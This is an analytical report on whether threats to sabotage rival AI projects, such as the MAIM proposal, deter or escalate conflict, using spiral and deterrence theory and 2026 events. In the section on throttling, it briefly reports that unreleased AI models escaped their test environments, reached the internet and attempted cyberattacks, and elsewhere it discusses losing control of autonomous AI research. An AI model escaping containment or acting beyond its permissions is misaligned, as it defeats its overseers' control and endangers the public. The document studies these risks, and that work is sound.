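# Threats Against AI Projects: Deterrence or Spiral?

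## What do the spiral model and the deterrence model say?

Some strategists have proposed that a state threaten to sabotage a rival's artificial intelligence project if the project comes close to giving the rival a decisive advantage. Suppose one government announces that it will disable another's largest AI data center, by cyberattack or missile, if the other tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the target's leaders wanted to dominate and assumed that nobody would dare to stop them, they learn from the threat that they were wrong, and they may give up. If they wanted only to be safe, and were building the system because they feared what the threatening government would do with one of its own, the threat confirms their fear and gives them a stronger reason to finish first.

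The theory behind these two reactions comes from *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (Jervis, 1976), in which the American political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two accounts of how conflicts grow. In the deterrence model, wars start because an aggressor doubts its opponents' resolve, so firmness keeps the peace. In the spiral model, states that want only security frighten each other with measures that each considers defensive, so they can avoid conflict by reassuring each other.

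Deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by threatening a response whose harm to it would outweigh any gain. A preventive attack aims to stop a future shift in power when no enemy strike is imminent, while a preemptive attack aims to beat a strike that the attacker thinks is imminent. Sabotage of an unfinished AI project would usually be preventive. Fuerst (2010) notes in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts* that scholars commonly explain preventive attacks by a rising state's inability to bind itself not to exploit its strength later, which gives a declining state a motive to act while it still can.

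Two kinds of state appear throughout the theory. A security-seeking state would accept the existing order if it felt safe. A greedy state wants to expand or dominate for reasons other than safety. Jervis mostly called them "status-quo powers" and "aggressors." The political scientist Charles Glaser preferred "greedy" and "not-greedy," because a so-called status-quo power may be unwilling to accept the status quo, and may even start a war, if it sees no other way to be safe (Glaser 1992, *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*).

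### The security dilemma

The spiral model grew out of the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in a 1950 article. Groups with no authority above them gather power to protect themselves from one another, and each group's gains make the others less safe. The British historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same problem in 1951, emphasizing what each side can know. Leaders are sure that their own intentions are harmless, but their neighbors cannot see into their minds and so cannot be sure.

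Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked when this trap is severe and when it is mild. A householder who puts bars on the windows or moves to a safer neighborhood alarms only criminals. States rarely have such options, because the forces that protect them can usually hurt others too. Jervis wrote in his 1976 book, in a passage quoted by the NonZero Newsletter, that states seeking the ability to defend themselves get "too much and too little". They get too much because they also gain the ability to attack, and too little because their neighbors arm in response.

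Jervis's standard example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet threatened every state that had a coast, overseas trade or colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, the British concluded that it could only be meant for use against them. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. The German navy was indeed directed against Britain, but the Germans knew, and the British tended to forget, that in any quarrel the Royal Navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade.

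Knowing a rival's present intentions perfectly would not solve the problem either, because leaders change their minds and cannot bind their successors. A state therefore has some reason to worry about what a peaceful neighbor could do in ten years with the power it is acquiring today.

Jervis used simple games to show how players who share a goal can still miss it. In the Stag Hunt, which he took from Rousseau, several men can trap a stag if all of them stay at their posts, and then everyone eats well. If one man leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a rabbit and the rest get nothing. All of them prefer the stag. Yet a hunter may suspect that another does not understand the plan, or cannot control himself at the sight of a rabbit, or distrusts some third man. If he voices the suspicion he makes things worse, since the others now have cause to doubt him. Cooperation here corresponds to disarmament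 and defection to arming. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken rank the same four outcomes differently:

| Game | Best outcome for a player | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Both cooperate | Player alone defects | Both defect | Player alone cooperates |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Player alone defects | Both cooperate | Both defect | Player alone cooperates |
| Chicken | Player alone defects | Both cooperate | Player alone cooperates | Both defect |

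In the Stag Hunt, a player who trusts the others has no reason to defect. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, so trust doesn't remove the reason to defect. Repeating that game indefinitely makes it more like the Stag Hunt, because each player would then give up the power to defect if the others did too.

Officials sometimes draw up such rankings themselves. Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, Britain would gain. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have spent a lot of money without improving its position. The memorandum recommended building and did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

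Jervis thinks the most important payoff is the last one in the top two rows, what a side loses by cooperating while the other side defects. He calls it the cost of being exploited. A starving man will chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions, because he cannot survive being wrong. Likewise, a state that others could easily destroy has to be suspicious, keep a large army and perhaps attack at the slightest provocation. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does before it chooses. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could let an aggressor show his intentions before opposing him, while Austria, with strong powers all around, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbors' internal politics.

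How exposed a state feels depends partly on judgment. American opponents of a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Its advocates thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union built one first. People who expect the first superintelligence to settle the balance of power permanently, like those advocates, believe they could not survive coming second, so they will find restraint hard.

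A state can therefore make cooperation likelier by making its rival less vulnerable, though this sounds perverse. Around 1960 some American defense analysts argued that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles in hardened shelters. The drawback is that a less vulnerable rival is harder to coerce. Assurance, the promise that a target will not be harmed if it complies, serves the same purpose by reducing what the target expects to lose by giving way.

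Threats are best suited to the game of Chicken, where each side would rather yield than suffer a total breakdown, so whoever convincingly commits to standing firm can make the other back down. Much of the classic reasoning about deterrence comes from this game. But that reasoning holds only if breakdown is the worst outcome for the target. Jervis warns that if the threatener cannot make it the worst outcome, coercion will probably fail in the short run, because the target can refuse, and will be dangerous in the long run, because the target will probably conclude that the threatener is aggressive. Breakdown would not be the worst outcome for a government that regards a rival's superintelligence as worse than a damaged data center.

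### How each model works

The MIT political scientist Stephen Van Evera restated both models as causal sequences in an OpenCourseWare handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. Both sequences start with a government picking a policy that it wrongly believes will make another state behave better.

In the deterrence model, the mistake is to make concessions. A defender gives something up and expects gratitude, or at least calm. The other state concludes that its threats worked and that more threats will win more concessions, so it makes new demands. Eventually the defender announces that it will fight, but by then the other state has learned to dismiss such warnings. It pushes too far, and a war begins that neither side expected at that moment. Under this model, states should stay firm from the start, because threats of punishment are safer than concessions.

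In the spiral model, punishing or threatening another state is a mistake, and the right policy is conciliation. Punishment or threats anger or frighten the other state, which then widens its aims or becomes more willing to use force. The first state sees this worse behavior, decides that its punishment was too mild, and adds to it. The other state grows more belligerent still, and two states with only minor differences can end up at war.

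Van Evera counts one misperception in the spiral model and two in the deterrence model. In the spiral model, the punishing state wrongly expects punishment to improve the other state's behavior. In the deterrence model, the appeaser wrongly expects concessions to improve the other state's behavior, and the appeased state then wrongly expects the appeaser's later threats to be empty. This second misperception in the deterrence model causes much of the harm, because it leads an aggressor to cross a line the defender will actually defend.

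Jervis places the errors slightly differently from Van Evera. In a sentence from his 1976 book, which Domsalla quotes in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, he writes that deterrence theorists worry that aggressors will underestimate the defenders' resolve, while spiral theorists believe that each side will overestimate the other's hostility. In Jervis's spiral, both sides are mistaken, whereas Van Evera's requires only that the punishing side misjudge what punishment achieves. The two versions are compatible, because a state that exaggerates its rival's hostility will also tend to choose punishment.

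The two models are compatible in both versions. Someone can accept both and recommend threats against a greedy state and reassurance for a frightened one. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, says that people who argue over the models are mostly arguing about the other state's intentions. Greedy and frightened states look alike from outside, so Van Evera's handout offers tests for choosing between the models, such as whether the other state is an aggressor and knows that it is.

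A conflict can escalate even when nobody is mistaken. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, describes a state that knows its weapons threaten its neighbor and expects a hostile response, but arms anyway because it sees no other way to be safe. He calls such a spiral a tragedy and reserves the name "spiral model" for blunders. Some states blunder because they believe that other states generally give in to threats. Others do not realize what their neighbors care about, as when Kaiser Wilhelm II failed to see that Britain had a vital interest in preventing any one state from dominating Europe. Better information can cure a blunder but does little for a tragedy, because the fear in a tragedy is accurate. Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, which suggests that real spirals will often contain elements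 of both tragedy and blunder.

### 1914 and the 1930s

Jervis sometimes called the spiral model the "World War I model" and the deterrence model the "World War II model," though the history fits these names less neatly than one might expect.

Bismarck's wars in the previous century were quick, fairly cheap and decisive, and before 1914 observers assumed that the next war would be the same. European governments therefore secured allies in advance, spent heavily on arms and reacted sharply to one another's increases. In the July crisis of 1914, leaders on both sides believed that whoever moved first could drive deep enough to disrupt the enemy's mobilization, and they knew that the other side believed it too. Jervis contrasts this with the navies. Everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal fortifications protected a fleet in its own ports, so at sea each side prepared to defend and no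 race to strike first developed. On land, the generals soon learned that trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage. If they had known this earlier, Jervis writes, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

Many in Britain concluded from this that skillful conciliation could have avoided the war, and they were predisposed to see in Hitler a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security, but Hitler wanted more, and in Jervis's words the policy "helped destroy Europe." In the summer of 1939, after years of British concessions, Hitler doubted that Britain would fight, which is the second misperception Van Evera counts.

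Yet Jervis came to think that both world wars could have happened without the misperceptions associated with them. Hitler preferred fighting to any settlement that Britain and France could accept, so seeing their resolve more clearly might only have led him to fight on better terms. In 1914, the Germans would probably have gone to war even if they had known that Britain, France and Russia would all oppose them. They also believed that their position would worsen with time, which could have led them to start a preventive war even without any pressure to preempt.

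Glaser observes that evidence of German desire for war in 1914 does not by itself refute the spiral model. A critic would also have to show that insecurity did not drive the desire. Rising tension does not always indicate a spiral, either. Japan and the United States exchanged ever harsher measures through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. According to Jervis, those exchanges mostly revealed an existing conflict, because Japan would risk defeat rather than give up dominating China, and the United States would fight rather than allow that. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Francis Gavin recalls his astonishment on realizing that Jervis did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War.

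### Offense, defense and the four worlds

If the security dilemma is always present, something must explain why it ruins some periods and barely troubles others. Jervis proposed two variables.

The first is whether offense or defense has the advantage. Offense has it when destroying the other's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. Van Evera, in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), thinks conquest is almost never easier than defense, so he says offense has the advantage when conquest is merely easier than usual. Jervis splits the question in two. One part is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar that its rival spends on forces for attack. The other is whether it is better to strike or to wait, given the forces that both sides already have.

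The cost of defense helps determine whether an arms race levels off. When defense is cheap, a state can restore its security with a smaller buildup than the one that alarmed it, and its rival can respond with a smaller one still. Suppose one side adds 100 guns. If each reaction is half the size of the last, the next additions are 50, 25 and so on, and the two sides together never add more than 200. If each reaction is a fifth larger than the last, the next additions are 120, 144, 173 and so on, and the total grows without limit. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) traces the idea of a spiral partly to the theories of L. F. Richardson, who modeled arms races mathematically.

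In a crisis, a state that expects war has a strong reason to attack first if striking first would bring victory, even if it would have preferred peace. When defense is strong, a frightened state can protect itself by fortifying its position, which doesn't alarm other states.

The second variable is whether an observer can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. Forts and fixed guns, for example, are defensive because they cannot cross a border. Russia built its railroads to a broader gauge than its neighbors used, which made it harder for an invader to bring in supplies and for Russia's own armies to attack beyond its borders. When such measures are enough to protect a state, security-seeking states can recognize each other by what they build. They also get warning when a greedy state starts to buy offensive weapons, and they can agree to ban weapons useful mainly for attack.

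Diplomats between the world wars spent a great deal of time trying to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and often despaired of it. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that the answer depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Context can also make a defensive weapon offensive. Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles only shot down planes that flew within range, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without their cover. Jervis still thought that some cases were clear, and that weapons and strategies that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. Nuclear weapons reverse the usual labels. When each side is safe only because it can retaliate against the other's cities, a system that protects cities is a threat, and a submarine-based missile is defensive if it is too inaccurate to destroy many military targets.

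Combining the two variables gives four worlds:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look the same** | First world: doubly dangerous. Security-seeking states arm and act like aggressors. | Second world: the dilemma exists, but states can often find compatible ways to be secure. |
| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | Third world: no security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Arms purchases give warning. | Fourth world: doubly stable. |

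Europe before 1914 came close to the first world, although Jervis admits that his theory does not easily explain how the powers got through several earlier crises without a war. Most of history resembles the second. For the third he had only a hypothetical case, in which both superpowers kept their missiles in submarines but had also learned to find and sink submarines. Jervis thought the fourth was also available before 1914, since machine guns and barbed wire already existed, but leaders did not understand their implications and behaved as if they lived in the first world.

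That example suggests that beliefs about the balance matter at least as much as the balance itself. It also hints at a weakness in the approach, since the experts of the day misjudged the balance. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, summarizes a large literature which holds that offensive advantage makes war more likely, and asks whether that advantage must always lead to worse outcomes. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* acknowledges that some critics doubt the approach is of much use. Jervis himself could not say which side the tanks and missiles of the 1970s favored. The two variables are much more useful as questions to ask about a new weapon than as a way to predict a war.

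### The deterrence model is narrower than deterrence theory

This report has so far used "deterrence" in two senses, partly because Jervis had no separate name for the deterrence model in 1976. Glaser warns that readers often mistake the model for deterrence theory in general, which concerns how threats of punishment can stop an opponent from acting and leaves much else unspecified. The model adds five assumptions: the adversary is highly expansionist; the two sides have few interests in common; the adversary understands that the defender is not greedy; the adversary takes concessions as a sign of weakness; and a retreat on one issue damages the defender's credibility on all the others.

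A person can therefore believe that a sabotage threat would deter without accepting the deterrence model. A frightened state can also be deterred if the punishment is severe enough and compliance looks safe. But someone who rejects the model cannot rely on its conclusion that firmness does no harm, because that conclusion rests largely on the third assumption, that the target already knows the threatener means only to defend itself. Glaser also objects that Jervis's two models leave out the state that is both greedy and insecure, which firmness may restrain and frighten at the same time.

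Jervis advised choosing a policy that would not fail disastrously if its assumptions about the other side proved wrong. Such a policy would need threats and a visible willingness to fight, but also promises and real attention to the other side's interests. He added that neither governments nor scholars had fully worked out how to do this.

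## What threats against AI projects have been made or proposed?

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage a rival's AI project for getting too far ahead. The proposals to make such threats come from researchers, think tanks and a former official. Governments have attacked data centers during a war and restricted the sale of AI chips, but neither is a threat to disable a project if it passes some point. Secret plans or private warnings could exist without leaving a public trace.

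### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. It is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed itself. Under MAIM, a state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Unlike nuclear retaliation, this sabotage would come before any attack, and critics dispute whether it counts as self-defense.

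The threat is supposed to guard against two dangers. The first is that the rival succeeds in building superintelligence and is the only state to have it. That state could speed up all of its military research and might find a weapon that let it subdue other countries without disabling their nuclear forces, such as a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure. It might even neutralize those forces by finding every submarine or shooting down every missile, an outcome Hendrycks and his co-authors call a "strategic monopoly." The second danger is that the rival loses control of its system and endangers everyone, including states that took no part in the race.

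If the target convinces its rivals that it can control the AI it is building, they will worry less about an accident but see its dominance as more likely.

Fully autonomous AI research, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion," carries both dangers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, all working around the clock. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. They think a state that ran such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it. But it is also the quickest route to a monopoly, so a government that feared coming second might take the risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race could come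 to accept a ten percent or higher risk of losing control.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis, treats AI-driven AI research as a spectrum with no single threshold. Laboratories already use AI to write code and to make their chips run better. At the far end of the spectrum, models would build their successors with no human involvement, which Rhodium's analysts consider not yet possible but perhaps close. A government that wanted to forbid "autonomous research" would have to specify how much human involvement to require.

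Hendrycks and colleagues also describe broader triggers. They write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities," and that a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. The first trigger could cover a project that is merely ahead, and the second depends on what the most nervous rival believes. They list defining thresholds among the open-ended problems that technical work alone cannot settle. But a state that relied on their text to predict its rivals' actions could not work out how much progress it could make without provoking sabotage.

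Their example of an escalation ladder has five levels:

1. Espionage against the people, devices and facilities of an AI developer.
2. Covert sabotage, which quietly spoils the development of a model. They also place the theft of a finished model here.
3. Overt cyberattacks that visibly disrupt data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same sites.
5. Broader hostilities, including attacks on many data centers at once and threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

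Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because the lower levels should be enough. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, as a precedent for covert sabotage. The lower levels appeal to an attacker because the victim may never find out, but that secrecy also makes them weaker deterrents, since nobody changes course because of a threat they haven't heard of. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge.

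### Prediction and recommendation

Much of the case for MAIM is a prediction. Hendrycks and colleagues say it "already describes the strategic picture," because wrecking a large AI project is fairly easy and protecting one is hard. Above-ground data centers cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Building them underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore predict that states will disable projects they fear, whether or not anyone recommends it, and that states that understand this will hold back.

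They state the prediction more confidently than their evidence supports. Two of their precedents are Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear program. Neither attack took place. These cases show that a shift in power can tempt people to consider a preventive attack, but not that governments will carry one out. Stuxnet is better evidence because it was an actual attack, though against a much weaker country than China or the United States.

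The paper recommends that states make their escalation ladders clear to each other, improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack, and agree not to fortify their data centers. It also recommends stabilizing measures such as inspections and remote sites for data centers.

A forecast by three private citizens that states will sabotage each other's AI projects commits no government to anything. But when a government publishes an escalation ladder and builds the means to carry it out, the target has to ask why, and why now. *Superintelligence Strategy* moves rather easily between prediction and policy. It holds that MAIM can stabilize the situation without lengthy treaty negotiations, as long as states recognize the position they are in, but they would most likely come to recognize it because somebody announced it.

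MAIM is also meant to be mutual, and the paper's main example of a target is American. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China suggested a Manhattan Project for advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that satellites would easily spot the project's facility and that China would not wait for the United States to finish it. They also dismiss a voluntary halt, because they expect states to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force.

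### The "Threat of Sabotage" regime

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, considered much the same arrangement and liked it less. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that believes superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Their research agenda describes four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI, and rates the risks of each:

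| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop AI development together, and eventually use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project: the US government races for control of AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
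| Threat of Sabotage: countries keep AI weak by threatening each other's projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Bad lock-in" means harmful conditions that become permanent, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship. The ratings come from two people who openly advocate the first row, so the numbers of highs and lows shouldn't carry much weight. But even though they want to slow AI down and think the threat of sabotage would do so, they rate its risk of war as high as that of an outright American race.

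Hendrycks and colleagues want threats to stop only destabilizing projects and spare ordinary commercial AI. Barnett and Scher's version would hold down AI capabilities in general, and they are much less sure that the arrangement would last. For it to last, rivals must be able to notice and respond within what Barnett and Scher call the breakout time, the time a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Rivals probably can while frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but they might get no warning if a little extra training could turn an existing model into a dangerous one.

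Security must also fall within a narrow range, good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but poor enough for a rival government to look inside and do damage. One of their research questions is what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be. Sabotage may also stop working after a few attempts, as each side fixes the weaknesses the other has used.

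Finally, they doubt that leaders would carry out the threat. Destroying data centers would be a dramatic step for the United States or China, and they say that past sabotage has mostly happened in wartime. But of their three examples, only the Allied sabotage of the Nazi nuclear program happened during a war. The other two, cyberattacks on the nuclear programs of Iran and North Korea, happened in peacetime. This history suggests that covert sabotage in peacetime is plausible and that open destruction is much less so.

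### Throttling and military strikes

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, propose using a threat to obtain an agreement. They wrote in October 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development. Shortly before, unreleased models had escaped their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. They argue that China will not sign a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The word suggests restricting what China can obtain, which is milder than breaking what it has built. China would also benefit from complying, because the United States would have to slow down too.

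Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made a harsher suggestion. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Stokes examines how the United States or China might gain or lose power as artificial general intelligence (AGI) emerges, meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. He then said at an online event that agencies such as the Department of Defense should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI project, including military strikes on data centers. Wilkins (2026) reported the remarks for the technology site Futurism in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*.

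Stokes asked what intelligence a strike would require, which is not quite the same as recommending one, and he no longer speaks for any government. Chinese coverage gave these distinctions less weight. The news site Guancha, in 观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), attributed the idea to the CNAS report and relayed the criticism that it was extremely reckless to treat a hypothetical technology as grounds for attacking civilian infrastructure. Kankan News went further in 看看新闻全球眼's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), which said that Stokes himself calls such an attack a "preventive strike" and presented the proposal as proof of the United States' real intentions.

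### Data centers in the Iran war

In early March 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Persian Gulf. According to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two of them in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged the third in Bahrain. Banking, payment and delivery services across the region went down.

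*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Fortune, 2026) reports that observers believe these were the first deliberate air strikes on data centers. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran targeted the Bahrain site because it supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its computing on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence tasks. Iran was therefore objecting to how its enemy was using the computers during a war, and said nothing about what a future AI might do.

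The strikes support one premise of MAIM, that data centers are expensive to hide and often physically vulnerable. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* makes this point in discussing the strikes. But they provide little evidence about whether a state would attack a data center in peacetime to stop an AI project.

In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a video threatening a much larger AI site, the $30 billion Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, built for OpenAI and its partners (The Next Web, *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). A spokesman said that if the United States attacked Iran's infrastructure, energy and technology facilities in the region with American shareholders would face "complete and utter annihilation" (IBTimes UK, *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu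 Dhabi*). The Guard had also named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets," including Nvidia and the Emirati firm G42 (w.media, *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*, 2026).

This official threat against an AI project had a clear condition, but the condition concerned American bombing, so OpenAI could not have satisfied Iran by halting all work at Stargate. On the top level of their ladder, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a state threatening other assets to stop an AI project, whereas Iran threatened an AI project to protect its power plants.

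The closest case to an attack on a rival's AI work came a few days later, when an American-Israeli strike on Sharif University of Technology in Tehran damaged a data center that supports Iran's AI platform (The New Arab, *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system*, 2026). Israel said it was attacking alleged military infrastructure at Iranian academic sites, while a professor at Sharif called it "a purely academic institution" (Associated Press, in Arab Times, *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems*, 2026). Business Today's *Why Iran’s Elite Sharif University of Technology got bombed* (2026) cites unspecified reports that the intended target may have been AI infrastructure linked to defense research. Even if those reports are right, the strike was part of a wider bombing campaign, and Israel's stated reason was not that Iran had crossed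 a limit on AI.

### Chip controls

The United States has done most to hold back Chinese AI by restricting exports. It began to control sales of AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in each of the next three years. Writing in a law journal, Steinfeld (2025) describes the controls as "broadly aimed at slowing down Chinese development in AI" and other technologies relevant to advanced weapons, but argues that in many ways they fail or risk failing. Officials may describe the policy's purpose differently.

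The policy has also been inconsistent. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman 2026) recounts that in August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling certain AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and that by December it had approved sales of the H200, a more capable Nvidia chip. The administration would probably not have let China buy chips it could use to build AGI if it were convinced that Chinese AGI would be a catastrophe.

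In November 2026 the administration returned to tighter restrictions. A new rule closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centers, and it added license requirements for five countries where the risk of diversion to China was high. Rhodium Group reports that Anthropic and many advocates of tighter controls argue that the United States can accept slowing its own AI development only if China slows down at the same time. This comes close to a declared aim of holding back a rival, but it comes from a company and its allies in a policy debate. Jensen Huang, until recently the head of Nvidia, argued against tighter controls, saying they would only push China toward self-reliance sooner.

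Unlike a sabotage threat, export controls take effect immediately, whether or not the target's AI has passed a given threshold. They can still produce the situation that MAIM's proponents warn about. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement and an end to H200 sales would widen the American lead in computing power in 2027 from six to twelve times what Chinese firms can use. If superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, a gap of that size would give China a reason to consider sabotage.

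## Would the target see a deterrent or a plan to attack?

China could make a sabotage threat as easily as receive one. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney's review of the MAIM debate for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats the United States as the target. In Delaney's version of the argument, China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds artificial superintelligence (ASI), so it sabotages American projects or threatens to, and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

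The last step depends on how officials in Washington read the threat. Backing down makes sense if they believe that China will leave American data centers alone once certain work stops, but it gains them little if they believe that China has already decided to cripple American AI and is waiting for an opportunity.

A target could accept that China wants only safety and still expect sabotage, because a frightened state may attack as readily as an ambitious one.

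### Threatening a capability

Most familiar deterrent threats are meant to prevent an act. In the nuclear standoff, each superpower threatened to retaliate if the other attacked, and a government that had no wish to attack lost nothing by complying. The threat also didn't make the state issuing it look aggressive, since even a peaceful state would want to hit back if attacked.

Under MAIM, a state would sabotage a rival's AI project because of what the rival is becoming able to do. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, compares such sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The comparison describes the mechanism fairly but would hardly reassure a target, since the United States and Israel were at war with Iran five months after the essay appeared.

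Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the nuclear peace. In his view, that peace held because each side could retaliate after any first strike, so neither had a reason to launch one. MAIM would make striking first the normal means of enforcement, and Mazarr calls it a threat of preventive war.

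To comply with such a threat, a government must not only stay peaceful but also hold back a technology that it may want for reasons unrelated to the threatener. The introduction to *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article from the Chinese military's newspaper, reports a prevailing expert view that China is not pursuing AGI. It cites the government's AI+ Action Plan of August 2025, which aims to spread AI through the economy, with adoption targets of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Chinese priorities may have changed since then. But officials who see their data centers mainly as industrial equipment would regard it as a pretext if they were accused of seeking dominance.

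The target would also want to know what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja treat fully autonomous AI research as a clear trigger but otherwise defend ambiguity, arguing that a vague threshold can still deter. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws that use loose words like "reasonable" also restrain people. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold such as "AGI" would mean too little to guide anyone, and they want governments to keep talking so that each learns how the other would respond to particular developments.

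The power grid is a poor comparison. A state loses almost nothing in peacetime by staying far away from an attack on American power stations, so exactly where the line is hardly matters to it. Staying far away from an undefined AI threshold could mean giving up years of economic growth and military modernization, so a country's leaders would want to work close to the line and would need to know where it is. The legal comparison has a different flaw, because a neutral judge decides what "reasonable" means, whereas the threatener would interpret its own threshold. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, if all other communication fails, the target will learn from the first acts of sabotage that it has gone too far.

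The target would also have to guess what the threatener can see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries will find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. A laboratory could stay below the threshold and still be attacked because of a bad intelligence report. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller warned in 2025 that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia," and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

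Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that the danger exists before any threat is made, but once a rival government has declared its policy, the target knows that this government intends to act on its guesses.

### Getting ready looks like getting started

A state that wants its threat of sabotage to be credible has to prepare the sabotage, and much of the preparation for a cyberattack takes place inside the target's networks. Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) explains why such intrusions frighten the target even when the intruder means no harm.

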